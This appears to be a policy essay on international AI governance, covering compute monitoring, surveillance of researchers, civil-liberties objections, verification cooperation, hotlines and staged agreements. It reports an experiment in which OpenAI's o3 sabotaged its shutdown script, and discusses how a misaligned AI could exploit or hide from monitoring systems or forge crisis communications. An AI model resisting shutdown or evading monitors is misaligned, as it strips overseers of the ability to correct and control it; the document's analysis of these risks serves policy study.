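How far governments need to lower the threshold depends on why the capability is dangerous. A system that finds software flaws may be much less dangerous after eight years, because defenders will have used better systems to find and fix those flaws. Governments could then stop restricting it. But if nobody has learned to control superintelligence by then, building one on eight chips would be as dangerous as building one on 100,000. People who expect a fast takeover have the strongest reason to keep lowering the threshold, so they have the most difficulty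 limiting surveillance.

### Watching researchers

Some AI research already needs very little compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half the algorithmic advances used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Even the 16-H100 limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would miss many such experiments, so the draft also restricts some research.

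Scher lists 28 ways to verify such restrictions without deciding which research to ban. Some are familiar, such as protecting whistleblowers, reviewing code and stationing auditors in AI companies. Others would monitor researchers closely. Inspectors could oversee monitoring software on researchers' work devices, interview them, and require some of them to work in secure rooms without personal phones. Governments could read research before publication, give lie-detector tests and run sting operations that offer people work on a fake secret project. Chips could run software that classifies users' prompts and the answers.

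Scher informally ranks the options by their benefits and drawbacks. Among the ways to find secret projects, whistleblowers rank first and stings rank last, just below lie detectors, whose reliability scientists have not established. For known companies, Scher prefers automated checks that pass a case to a person only when they find a possible violation. Scher warns that bad actors could use some methods for political repression, suppression of legitimate research and excessive surveillance. Some methods may prove undesirable after closer study, and Scher is unsure how easy it would be to verify compliance with research restrictions.

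Watching researchers might still reduce the need to watch everybody else. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier research, though broader definitions reach tens of millions. Scher informally guesses that a ban would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. That could let governments leave small computers unmonitored for much longer. If the ban slowed the fall in compute requirements from threefold to 1.2-fold a year, the task in the table would need 10,000 H100-equivalents after about 13 years and eight after about 52.

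This advantage may not last. AI systems are taking over more of the research, and copies of a capable system could work on hidden chips without any human researcher to interview. Scher notes that people have fewer moral and legal objections to monitoring AI systems than to monitoring people. But monitoring AI systems means classifying what runs on nearly every relevant cluster, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. The monitoring would include the prompts of people who use those clusters for ordinary work. Large experiments are easier to detect, and researchers often need them to test whether an idea works at scale, so restrictions on big clusters would still slow a secret project.

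### How monitoring can help concentrate power

A government could use an inspection system against its critics without changing much of the equipment. The people best able to warn the public about a dangerous AI project often work in the field, so they would be among the people it monitors. An interviewer looking for banned research could also ask who spoke to a journalist. Reviewers who can block a paper because it would speed up AI could also block one that shows a government's own system is unsafe. Even if nobody abused these powers, researchers might avoid controversial subjects to keep their permission to work.

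Controlling which models are approved would affect many more people. One of Scher's options is to restrict chips to running models on an official list. This could stop someone from running a dangerous system, but it would also let a small group decide which AI systems everyone may use. If people relied on those systems for news and advice, the group could favour models that supported its own position.

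Automation removes one of the usual limits on surveillance, the need for a large staff. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 to watch a country of around 16 million people. Officials have to be paid, and some refuse orders or leak them. If AI systems read the messages and choose whom to investigate, a government needs far fewer officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them. On that view, automated surveillance would weaken one of the protections against a gradual loss of control, because the state would depend on fewer people. People who are being watched may also be too afraid to object as AI systems take over more decisions.

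The same equipment could also be dangerous in a fast takeover. A misaligned AI system that gained access to the monitoring records would know where spare chips were and which researchers might notice it. If it ran the monitoring, it could also hide its own activity. Scher raises a similar concern that the systems reviewing code might be tricked or might try to sabotage verification.

Too little monitoring can also concentrate power. A company or army that trains advanced AI in secret may gain an advantage that nobody else can challenge. Outsiders can prevent this only if they know about the project. Monitoring focused on the largest developers and government laboratories would help protect people from powerful institutions, but monitoring that exempted armed forces while everyone else reported their computing would make people more vulnerable to those institutions.

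### Objections from civil-liberties groups

Civil-liberties groups developed many of the relevant objections in disputes about other records. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) joined a challenge to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which makes banks keep customer records and report large cash transactions. The ACLU feared the government would use bank records to identify its members and supporters. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld the law and called the ACLU's claim premature. Records of who rents AI chips could expose similar connections, for example between a political group and the company that analyses its data.

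A section of the 2001 Patriot Act let the government demand records relevant to a terrorism investigation. From 2006 a secret court accepted that this allowed the NSA to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, including those of people nobody suspected. The ACLU later sued, arguing that a list of calls can reveal a person's illness, religion or politics even if nobody listens to the calls. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had not authorised the programme. A federal privacy board had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

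A search for hidden data centres would raise an objection that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, made when police used electricity records to look for illegal cannabis farms: many things can cause high usage. In 2022 the group helped sue Sacramento's public electricity company, which had given police information about customers with high usage. A California court ruled in 2025 that the programme broke the state's privacy law.

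The group has also opposed government control over publishing code. It supported Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who challenged rules that required a licence to publish encryption software. In 1999 an appeals panel held that the rules unconstitutionally restrained speech before publication. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before a final decision, so the case set no binding precedent. Reviewing AI papers before publication would raise the same issue in the United States, though the government would probably have a stronger safety argument.

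These disputes are better evidence about customer records, electricity searches and research reviews than about chip registries. They don't show that a chip registry is harmful, since it needn't contain information about individuals. In the phone case, the government's legal power grew through a secret interpretation of an existing law, which the public had no chance to oppose.

### Keeping chip records separate from personal records

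A government could try to stop chip tracking from turning into surveillance of people by keeping records of chips separate from records of who uses them. The chip registry would contain serial numbers, sites and corporate owners. Cloud companies would keep their customers' names, and investigators would need a court's permission to link those names to the registry. An agency other than the police would run the registry, so that officers couldn't search it whenever they liked.

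Starting a registry early would make this separation easier to maintain. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip went straight into a known site, governments would have to search for hidden capacity only when the agreement began. Chip tracking can therefore reduce the later need for electricity records and informants.

The separation between tracking chips and tracking people weakens as clusters get smaller. A 10,000-chip site belongs to an organisation, and knowing its location reveals little about anyone's private life. But eight chips may belong to one researcher who keeps them in an office or at home, in which case tracking the chips would also mean tracking their owner.

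### How well the limits would hold

High thresholds are the simplest protection for ordinary users. The international proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The higher figure would affect far fewer people today. But if the compute needed for a given task falls by a factor of three each year, a task that needs 10²⁷ operations now would need only 10²⁴ in 6.3 years. Governments would then have to lower the threshold or give up control of that task.

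Even a fixed threshold can cover more people over time. American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since the early 1970s. That figure hasn't changed, but inflation has cut its real value by more than 80%, so the rule now covers transactions that are much smaller in real terms. Cheaper chips would have a similar effect on a fixed compute threshold. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If that price halved every three years, it would be about $60,000 after nine years, which many small businesses could afford.

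An exemption for consumer chips would keep most personal computers out of the system, and it would add little risk as long as dangerous tasks needed huge clusters. If five gaming cards could do the work of one H100, matching 100,000 H100s would take half a million cards, which somebody would probably notice, but matching eight would take only 40. Gaming cards exchange data more slowly, but better methods of training over slow connections would reduce that disadvantage. Scher mentions that an agreement might ban research into such methods, which would protect the hardware exemption by adding a restriction on research.

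Warrants would require investigators to give a judge reasons for searching a particular place. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve them. Warrants work best when outside evidence can single out a suspicious site. Suppose a test detects 90% of forbidden clusters and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sites. If ten of 1,000 large sites are forbidden, the test flags about 19, and nearly half of those are real violations. If 100 of a million small sites are forbidden, it flags about 10,000, and fewer than 1% of those are real violations. A careful judge would refuse most of those searches, so the dangerous clusters would probably remain hidden. Approving them all would let police search thousands of innocent people's premises.

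Purpose limits would stop agencies from using compute records for tax cases, immigration enforcement or political investigations, but they have to be narrowly worded. An early version of the Chip Security Act used the test "any foreign policy purpose", which would exclude very little, and the phone-records case shows how far officials can stretch a word such as "relevant". A narrow limit is no less useful when the threshold falls, but more people's records would be exposed if it failed.

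Detecting a gradual loss of control requires records that cover a long period, which conflicts with limits on how long records are kept. Governments could keep national totals for that purpose and delete customers' names after, say, 12 months. But an experiment that looks harmless today may seem important once the same amount of compute can produce a dangerous system. Investigators would then want old records of small jobs and might press for everyone's records to be kept longer. If investigators already had a suspect, a court could instead order a company to preserve particular records.

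Expiry dates make lawmakers decide again whether a power is worth keeping. They suit compute monitoring because its value declines as dangerous work moves to smaller computers. But an expiry date may not end a power. Congress set the section behind the phone-records programme to expire in 2005, then renewed it repeatedly until it lapsed in 2020. The case for renewing compute monitoring would also get stronger as the compute needed to build the dangerous system fell, because more people could build it by the time of each vote.

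Lawmakers could tie the expiry of monitoring powers to evidence as well as a date. For example, the power to search electricity records might end automatically if independent tests showed that most flagged sites were harmless. Lawmakers could also require a new law to lower the threshold below the size that outsiders can detect, about 10,000 H100-equivalents on present evidence. In the threefold example, that vote would come in about two years. They would have to decide whether the remaining danger justified watching much smaller computers, or whether to rely on better defences and restrictions on research.

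## Which investments help in every scenario, and how to choose when none does

Better defences would limit the damage a dangerous AI system could do, and they wouldn't require anyone to monitor small computers. Several other investments also help in more than one scenario and give no state much power over another. These investments have drawbacks, but much smaller ones than a joint shutdown or a worldwide search for hidden chips, which would help in one scenario but do harm in another.

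### Four questions for any investment

Nobody knows which catastrophe to prepare for, so an investment that helps in two or three scenarios is safer than one that helps in only one. The narrower investment may still be worthwhile if it does no harm in the other scenarios.

*Can a state aim it at a rival?* If so, the rival may stay out of the arrangement or prepare to strike first.

States should judge what an investment reveals by what a hostile government or a misaligned AI system could work out from it, which may be far more than officials meant to share.

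One test for choosing between investments is whether states can reverse them, because states will make the early decisions on poor evidence and may need to change course. Scher and colleagues discuss scrapping existing AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a state that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They prefer to keep the chips under monitoring so that people can go on using today's AI. Monitoring gives less warning of a breach but is much easier to undo.

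| Investment | Where it helps | Can a state aim it at a rival? | What it reveals | Can states reverse it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint research on verification | All three scenarios, if states use the results | Only through hidden flaws in shared tools | Some details of chips and their weaknesses | They can stop the project but not take back knowledge | Start now, in the open |
| Crisis hotlines and exercises | Fast takeover and conflict | Only by lying | Who decides, and how quickly | Yes | Start now, with ways to check messages |
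| Capacity to stop one's own systems | Fast takeover; some help in conflict | Not abroad, but at opponents at home | How long a stop takes | Yes | Start now, under legal limits |
| Shared safety standards | All three, modestly | Yes, as trade barriers | Little | Yes, though slowly | Begin with incident reporting |
| Software repair and pandemic defences | Fast takeover and conflict | Indirectly, if only one side has protection | Flaws and gaps in readiness | Rarely necessary | Start now and share widely |

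### What rivals could research together

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) judges possible joint projects by four risks. Joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets about other sensitive technology (such as the computer systems behind a power grid), or let a partner do harm, for instance by planting a flaw in shared software.

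Bucknall and colleagues apply these criteria to four areas and find that cooperation is easier on verification research and shared protocols (written procedures and best practices). They expect more difficulty with shared infrastructure, such as research software and computing clusters, and with joint evaluations of what AI models can do, but they don't rule out either. Their ranking reflects how risky cooperation would be in each area. They did not compare how much good it would do, so the ranking doesn't show where states most need to cooperate.

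Verification research is a good investment because a method for proving how much compute a training run used doesn't help anyone train a better model. Partners can also limit what information a method collects. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let others photograph their territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Cooperation is riskier when researchers need to know how a chip works in detail, or when a partner could build in a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such verification tools in public and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw.

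The main objection is that safety research can leak capabilities. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, which has inspired more efficient designs in a few cases. China's researchers would probably make most such discoveries themselves eventually, but RAND thinks even a few months' lead could matter. This is a good reason to keep interpretability out of a joint verification project, but it barely applies to power meters, network taps and most other verification techniques.

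States could gain from the research even if they never signed a treaty. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that companies could use the same tools to prove to customers which model they are dealing with, or that nobody is copying their data. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated one such tool. It lets organisations inspect a piece of code together and then run it on private data without showing each other the data. Harack thinks the industry could use this widely now, but would not rely on it to protect state secrets from the United States or China.

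Shared protocols reveal little because they mostly record what both sides already know. A common definition of an AI incident would also make countries' records comparable and help people notice a gradual loss of control. The United States might learn from China here, since RAND found in early 2025 that all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting.

Standards can also favour whoever writes them. Bucknall and colleagues describe how Chinese companies and officials pushed their preferred telecommunications standards through an international body, which let China impose them on foreign firms under a trade rule meant to prevent favouritism. They regard this case as an exception. A weak safety standard may do more harm by reassuring people about an unsafe system. Incident reporting is a sensible place to begin, because a poor first version would result in bad statistics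 rather than the approval of a dangerous model.

Evaluations are harder to share because developers can use a good test of a dangerous ability to see what to improve. Methods for getting a model to do its best in a test can also make it more useful elsewhere. For example, telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from an international meeting of scientists, nevertheless includes risk evaluations among the areas where rivals have a common interest. Rivals could share tests for false or biased answers fairly safely, but they would be more reluctant to share tests for hacking or weapons design, which matter more in a takeover or a war.

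### The debate over sharing nuclear locks

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States explained to the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, the code locks on American nuclear weapons. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because both sides would be safer if nobody could set off a weapon without authorization, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. The Soviet Union later fitted locks of its own, though it is hard to tell how much the American explanation contributed.

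The United States did not reach a similar arrangement with China or Pakistan. RAND blames this partly on a lack of earlier contact between experts, and recommends talking to Chinese AI specialists now so that cooperation is possible later. American officials also feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it trusted the locks. After September 2001, the Bush administration considered supplying the locks but decided that the law did not allow it, according to a 2007 New York Times report. The administration paid for other security equipment and training instead. Pakistani officials suspected that American locks might contain a secret kill switch. Pakistan says it has since developed its own locks.

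These cases suggest that it is better to share an idea that a rival can implement itself than to supply a finished device, which the rival may refuse to trust. They don't show whether safety technology encourages risk-taking. RAND warns that AI "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously", but nobody has measured whether nuclear locks encouraged risk-taking.

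### Hotlines and exercises

A hotline lets leaders explain an event before a rival misinterprets it. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS Liberty, the United States launched aircraft towards a war zone where the Soviet Union had allies. Washington used its hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to help the ship. An American president shutting down a dangerous AI system might need to send a similar message.

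But the caller may lie. In 1962 Robert Kennedy had a private channel to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, through an intelligence officer, Georgi Bolshakov. Bolshakov passed on an assurance that the Soviet weapons going to Cuba were defensive, but they included nuclear missiles. A misaligned AI system might also forge a call or tamper with the records one side sends.

Evidence that an incident was an accident helps more than assurances. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 50% chance that a failure in the country's data centres was an accident. If a rival calls to say it was, but would say so either way, the leader's estimate should stay at 50%. If the rival also sends technical records that an innocent state could always supply, and a guilty one could fake convincingly only one time in five, the estimate should rise to 83%. States would have to agree beforehand on what records to send,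 and exchange codes in person so that each could recognise a genuine call.

In a crisis, officials would have to answer each other's calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Exercises can settle who answers and what they may say, but they also show a rival how quickly leaders decide. Participants should therefore use invented AI systems and avoid rehearsing their real plans.

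Exercises that convince leaders to take superintelligence seriously could make an AI takeover less likely but a preventive attack more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction may neglect the danger of rogue AI but are also less likely to start a war to prevent a rival from building it. Organisers could reduce the risk of an attack by having the two sides practise a response together rather than practise against each other. A hotline's secrecy also leaves gaps in the public record, which publishing its records after a fixed period would eventually fill.

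### Stopping one's own systems

Each government could prepare to stop any AI system on its territory by cutting power, closing cloud accounts and ordering developers to withdraw models. The power switch should be out of the system's reach. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), from an American defence think tank, describes a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research with OpenAI's model o3. The model sabotaged its shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and still did so in seven of 100 when the researchers told it to allow the shutdown. The setting was artificial and the model is now old, but the result is a good reason not to rely on shutdown software that the AI system can edit.

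This capacity poses little threat to a foreign rival, but it gives the government power over domestic companies, newspapers and opposition parties as they come to depend on AI. The law could require a court to review any stop within days and the government to publish its reasons later.

The strongest argument for a joint shutdown power is that a state acting alone can't stop copies of an AI that are running abroad, and it may lose its lead. A more modest arrangement is for two states to rehearse on the same day. Each would shut down a few of its own data centres and tell the other how long it took, without revealing its methods. In an emergency they could then shut down in parallel, though neither could force the other to act or disable the other's chips itself.

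### Software repair and pandemic defences

AI systems have made it much easier to find flaws in software. Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, including one that was 27 years old. Fixing these flaws makes it harder for a misaligned system to spread and for a hostile state to attack hospitals or power supplies. Early detection of new diseases, stocks of good masks and faster vaccine production would help against an engineered pathogen whether an AI system, an army or a terrorist released it. They would also help in natural pandemics, so the money would not be wasted even if no AI catastrophe occurred.

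Better defences may encourage a state to take more risks. If they halved the damage from each accident or attack but led governments to tolerate twice as many dangerous projects, expected damage would stay the same. Defences that only one side has are worse, because an army with a secret vaccine could more safely use the disease as a weapon. Sharing vaccines and software fixes widely removes most of that advantage. However, fixing common software would also close some of the gaps a rival could use to sabotage an AI project, which could weaken deterrence based on the threat of sabotage.

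Scher and colleagues support defensive work but don't think it is sufficient. Some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always take fewer resources to carry out than to prevent. Even where defenders could eventually win, AI systems may be able to attack power and water networks before anyone has finished securing them. This possible delay is a strong argument against relying on defences alone, but it also makes early repairs more valuable.

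### When a tool helps in one scenario and harms in another

States face a harder choice with the more powerful tools. Suppose a tool cuts the risk of a fast takeover by 30% but raises the risk of a major conflict by 10%, and that the two catastrophes are equally bad. If the risk of takeover is 5% and the risk of conflict is 20%, the tool removes 1.5 percentage points of takeover risk (30% of 5%) and adds 2 points of conflict risk (10% of 20%). The total rises by 0.5 points, so it would be better not to build the tool.

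Now suppose engineers redesign the tool, perhaps by requiring a quorum of states to approve its use, so that it raises the risk of conflict by only 2%. The harm falls to 0.4 points, and the tool reduces overall risk by 1.1 points.

To find the break-even point, let *a* be the proportion by which a tool cuts takeover risk and *b* the proportion by which it raises conflict risk. Let *t* and *c* be the two risks without the tool, and let *h* be how many times as bad a takeover would be as a conflict. The tool reduces expected harm when

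*a* × *t* × *h* > *b* × *c*, or equivalently *t* > (*b* × *c*) / (*a* × *h*).

With equal harms and a 20% risk of conflict, the original tool is worth building only if the risk of takeover is above 6.7%. For the redesigned tool, the threshold is 1.3%.

| Risk of fast takeover | Original tool | Redesigned tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Adds 1.7 points | Adds 0.1 points |
| 5% | Adds 0.5 points | Removes 1.1 points |
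| 10% | Removes 1.0 points | Removes 2.6 points |
| 20% | Removes 4.0 points | Removes 5.6 points |

Experts disagree across this whole range. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of AI researchers put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, once AI outperforms people at every task. Yoshua Bengio, the most cited living scientist, said 20% that year, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said 10–25%. These figures cover several kinds of catastrophe, so they can't simply stand in for *t*. But they show that well-informed people could agree on everything else about the original tool and still disagree about whether to build it.

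A redesign can make that disagreement matter less. Someone who puts the risk of takeover at 2% and someone who puts it at 20% would disagree about whether to accept the original tool, but both would accept the redesigned one. Redesigns often make a tool slower or weaker, so states should check how much benefit they are giving up. At the starting risks of 5% and 20%, the redesigned tool's benefits would still equal its harms if it cut takeover risk by only 8% instead of 30%.

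Nobody has measured *a* or *b* for any real tool, and the two risks are not independent. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence raises the chance of both war and losing control of AI, partly because competitors cut corners on safety. A tool that frightened a rival into racing harder could raise the risk of takeover it was meant to reduce. The formula is more useful for finding which estimate people disagree about than for calculating an answer.

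### Why people set different priorities

People who prioritize a halt usually give a takeover much more weight than any other catastrophe. Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive a war, a wave of unemployment or the misuse of AI, but might never recover from a takeover. If a takeover is ten times as bad as a conflict, even the original tool is worth building once the risk of takeover passes 0.7%. Scher and colleagues want a halt that can last decades if necessary, until researchers have been solving alignment problems for years and agree that their methods work. They think a five-year pause might help a lot, but that nobody can be confident it would be enough. They also don't want to rely on AI systems to solve the problem faster, because the early systems might be misaligned.

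The weak point in their case is that the harms of a halt may also be very large or permanent. A nuclear war could kill a substantial part of humanity, and a government that used the controls to entrench itself might be impossible to remove.

That last possibility most worries people who fear concentrated power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a small group could use AI to seize a country, because it would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials who might refuse. On this view, comparing only takeover and conflict leaves out a third harm. If the redesigned tool also raised the risk of such a seizure by a tenth, from 15% to 16.5%, its benefit of 1.1 points would become a loss of 0.4 points. A quorum of governments would not prevent this, since each might be tempted to use the tool at home.

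Scher and colleagues answer that narrow legal powers, shared control and openness would reduce the abuse, and they expect an unregulated race to concentrate power even more. Both sides could be right about the dangers they fear. They do agree that neither a company nor a government should build superintelligence in secret.

Sceptics question whether arms control for AI would work at all. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to sign an agreement, break it and rely on American courts to hold the United States to it. They also think compliance would be almost impossible to verify because AI has both civilian and military uses. They compare AI cooperation to Atoms for Peace, an American programme from 1953 that spread civilian nuclear technology, some of which ended up in weapons programmes. Dodge and Hochberg would rather deny China advanced chips and move as fast as possible.

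They think *a* in the formula is close to zero. If cheating cut a tool's effect to a fifth of what its designers hoped, the original version would be worth building only if the risk of takeover exceeded 33%.

Their argument is strongest against agreements on how people use AI, which inspectors can hardly observe, and weaker against limits on very large training runs, which are easier to detect. Dodge and Hochberg complain that existing export controls let chips through, so denying chips to a rival would also require better chip tracking. Their approach is compatible with the two investments in the table that need no trust in a rival, which are a state's defences and its ability to stop its own systems. The largest gap in their case is the risk from speed itself. They cite o3's resistance to shutdown as a sign of how dangerous the technology is becoming, but do not explain how a state that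 goes as fast as possible would keep control of it.

The working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) raises a similar doubt without assuming that China is especially dishonest. It compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on eight points, including how easily states can verify limits, separate civilian from military use and keep newcomers out, and finds AI harder to control on all eight. It also cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on such weapons. But countries already at war are the least likely to accept limits, so the example is weaker evidence about rivals at peace.

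*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Center for a New American Security, 2022) takes a middle position on whether arms control can work for military AI. It finds that states rarely give up a weapon that could decide a war, which supports the doubters. But arms control has worked when the limit was clear and only a few countries had to agree. For instance, the ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently has held, partly because it is narrow and still allows lasers that dazzle temporarily. By this reasoning, a clear limit on the largest training runs, agreed between the few states able to carry them out, is more likely to work than a ban on military AI.

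### Building in stages

States can start with limited agreements before they settle these disputes. Baker (2023) found in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. International inspectors started with research reactors and later covered every nuclear facility in a country. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their more important long-range ones. CNAS sees the same pattern in other agreements, such as the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, which probably made the 2008 ban on cluster munitions easier to reach.

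Scher and colleagues also propose stages for their halt, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. The first stage could be the investments in the table. States might then register new chips and admit inspectors to a few civilian data centres. They might consider shared controls only after testing whether the inspections worked and what information they leaked. At each stage, a state should ask whether it would still be better off if its rival went no further. If not, the rival could take the benefits of that stage and then withdraw.

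The value of waiting can be estimated. Suppose the risk of takeover is equally likely to be 1% or 15%, and states will learn which before they need the original tool. Building it now would reduce the risk by 0.4 percentage points on average. If states wait, they can build the tool only if the risk is 15%, when it would remove 2.5 points, and not build it if the risk is 1%, when it would do harm. This reduces the risk by 1.25 points on average, so waiting is better if states have more than a 32% chance of still being able to build the tool in time.

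That chance may be lower than it looks. Scher and colleagues point out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another such advance could come with little warning. Early versions of an oversight system can also fail. Baker notes that Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite international inspections, and that governments strengthened the inspections only afterwards. After a fast takeover, nobody would be able to fix the system.

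States can shorten the delay by preparing the slowest parts early. Draft rules, trained inspectors and tested prototypes would save months or years without giving anyone a working weapon. Putting a dormant off-switch in chips that a rival already uses would save more time, but the H20 dispute suggests that the rival would feel threatened as soon as it suspected the switch was there.
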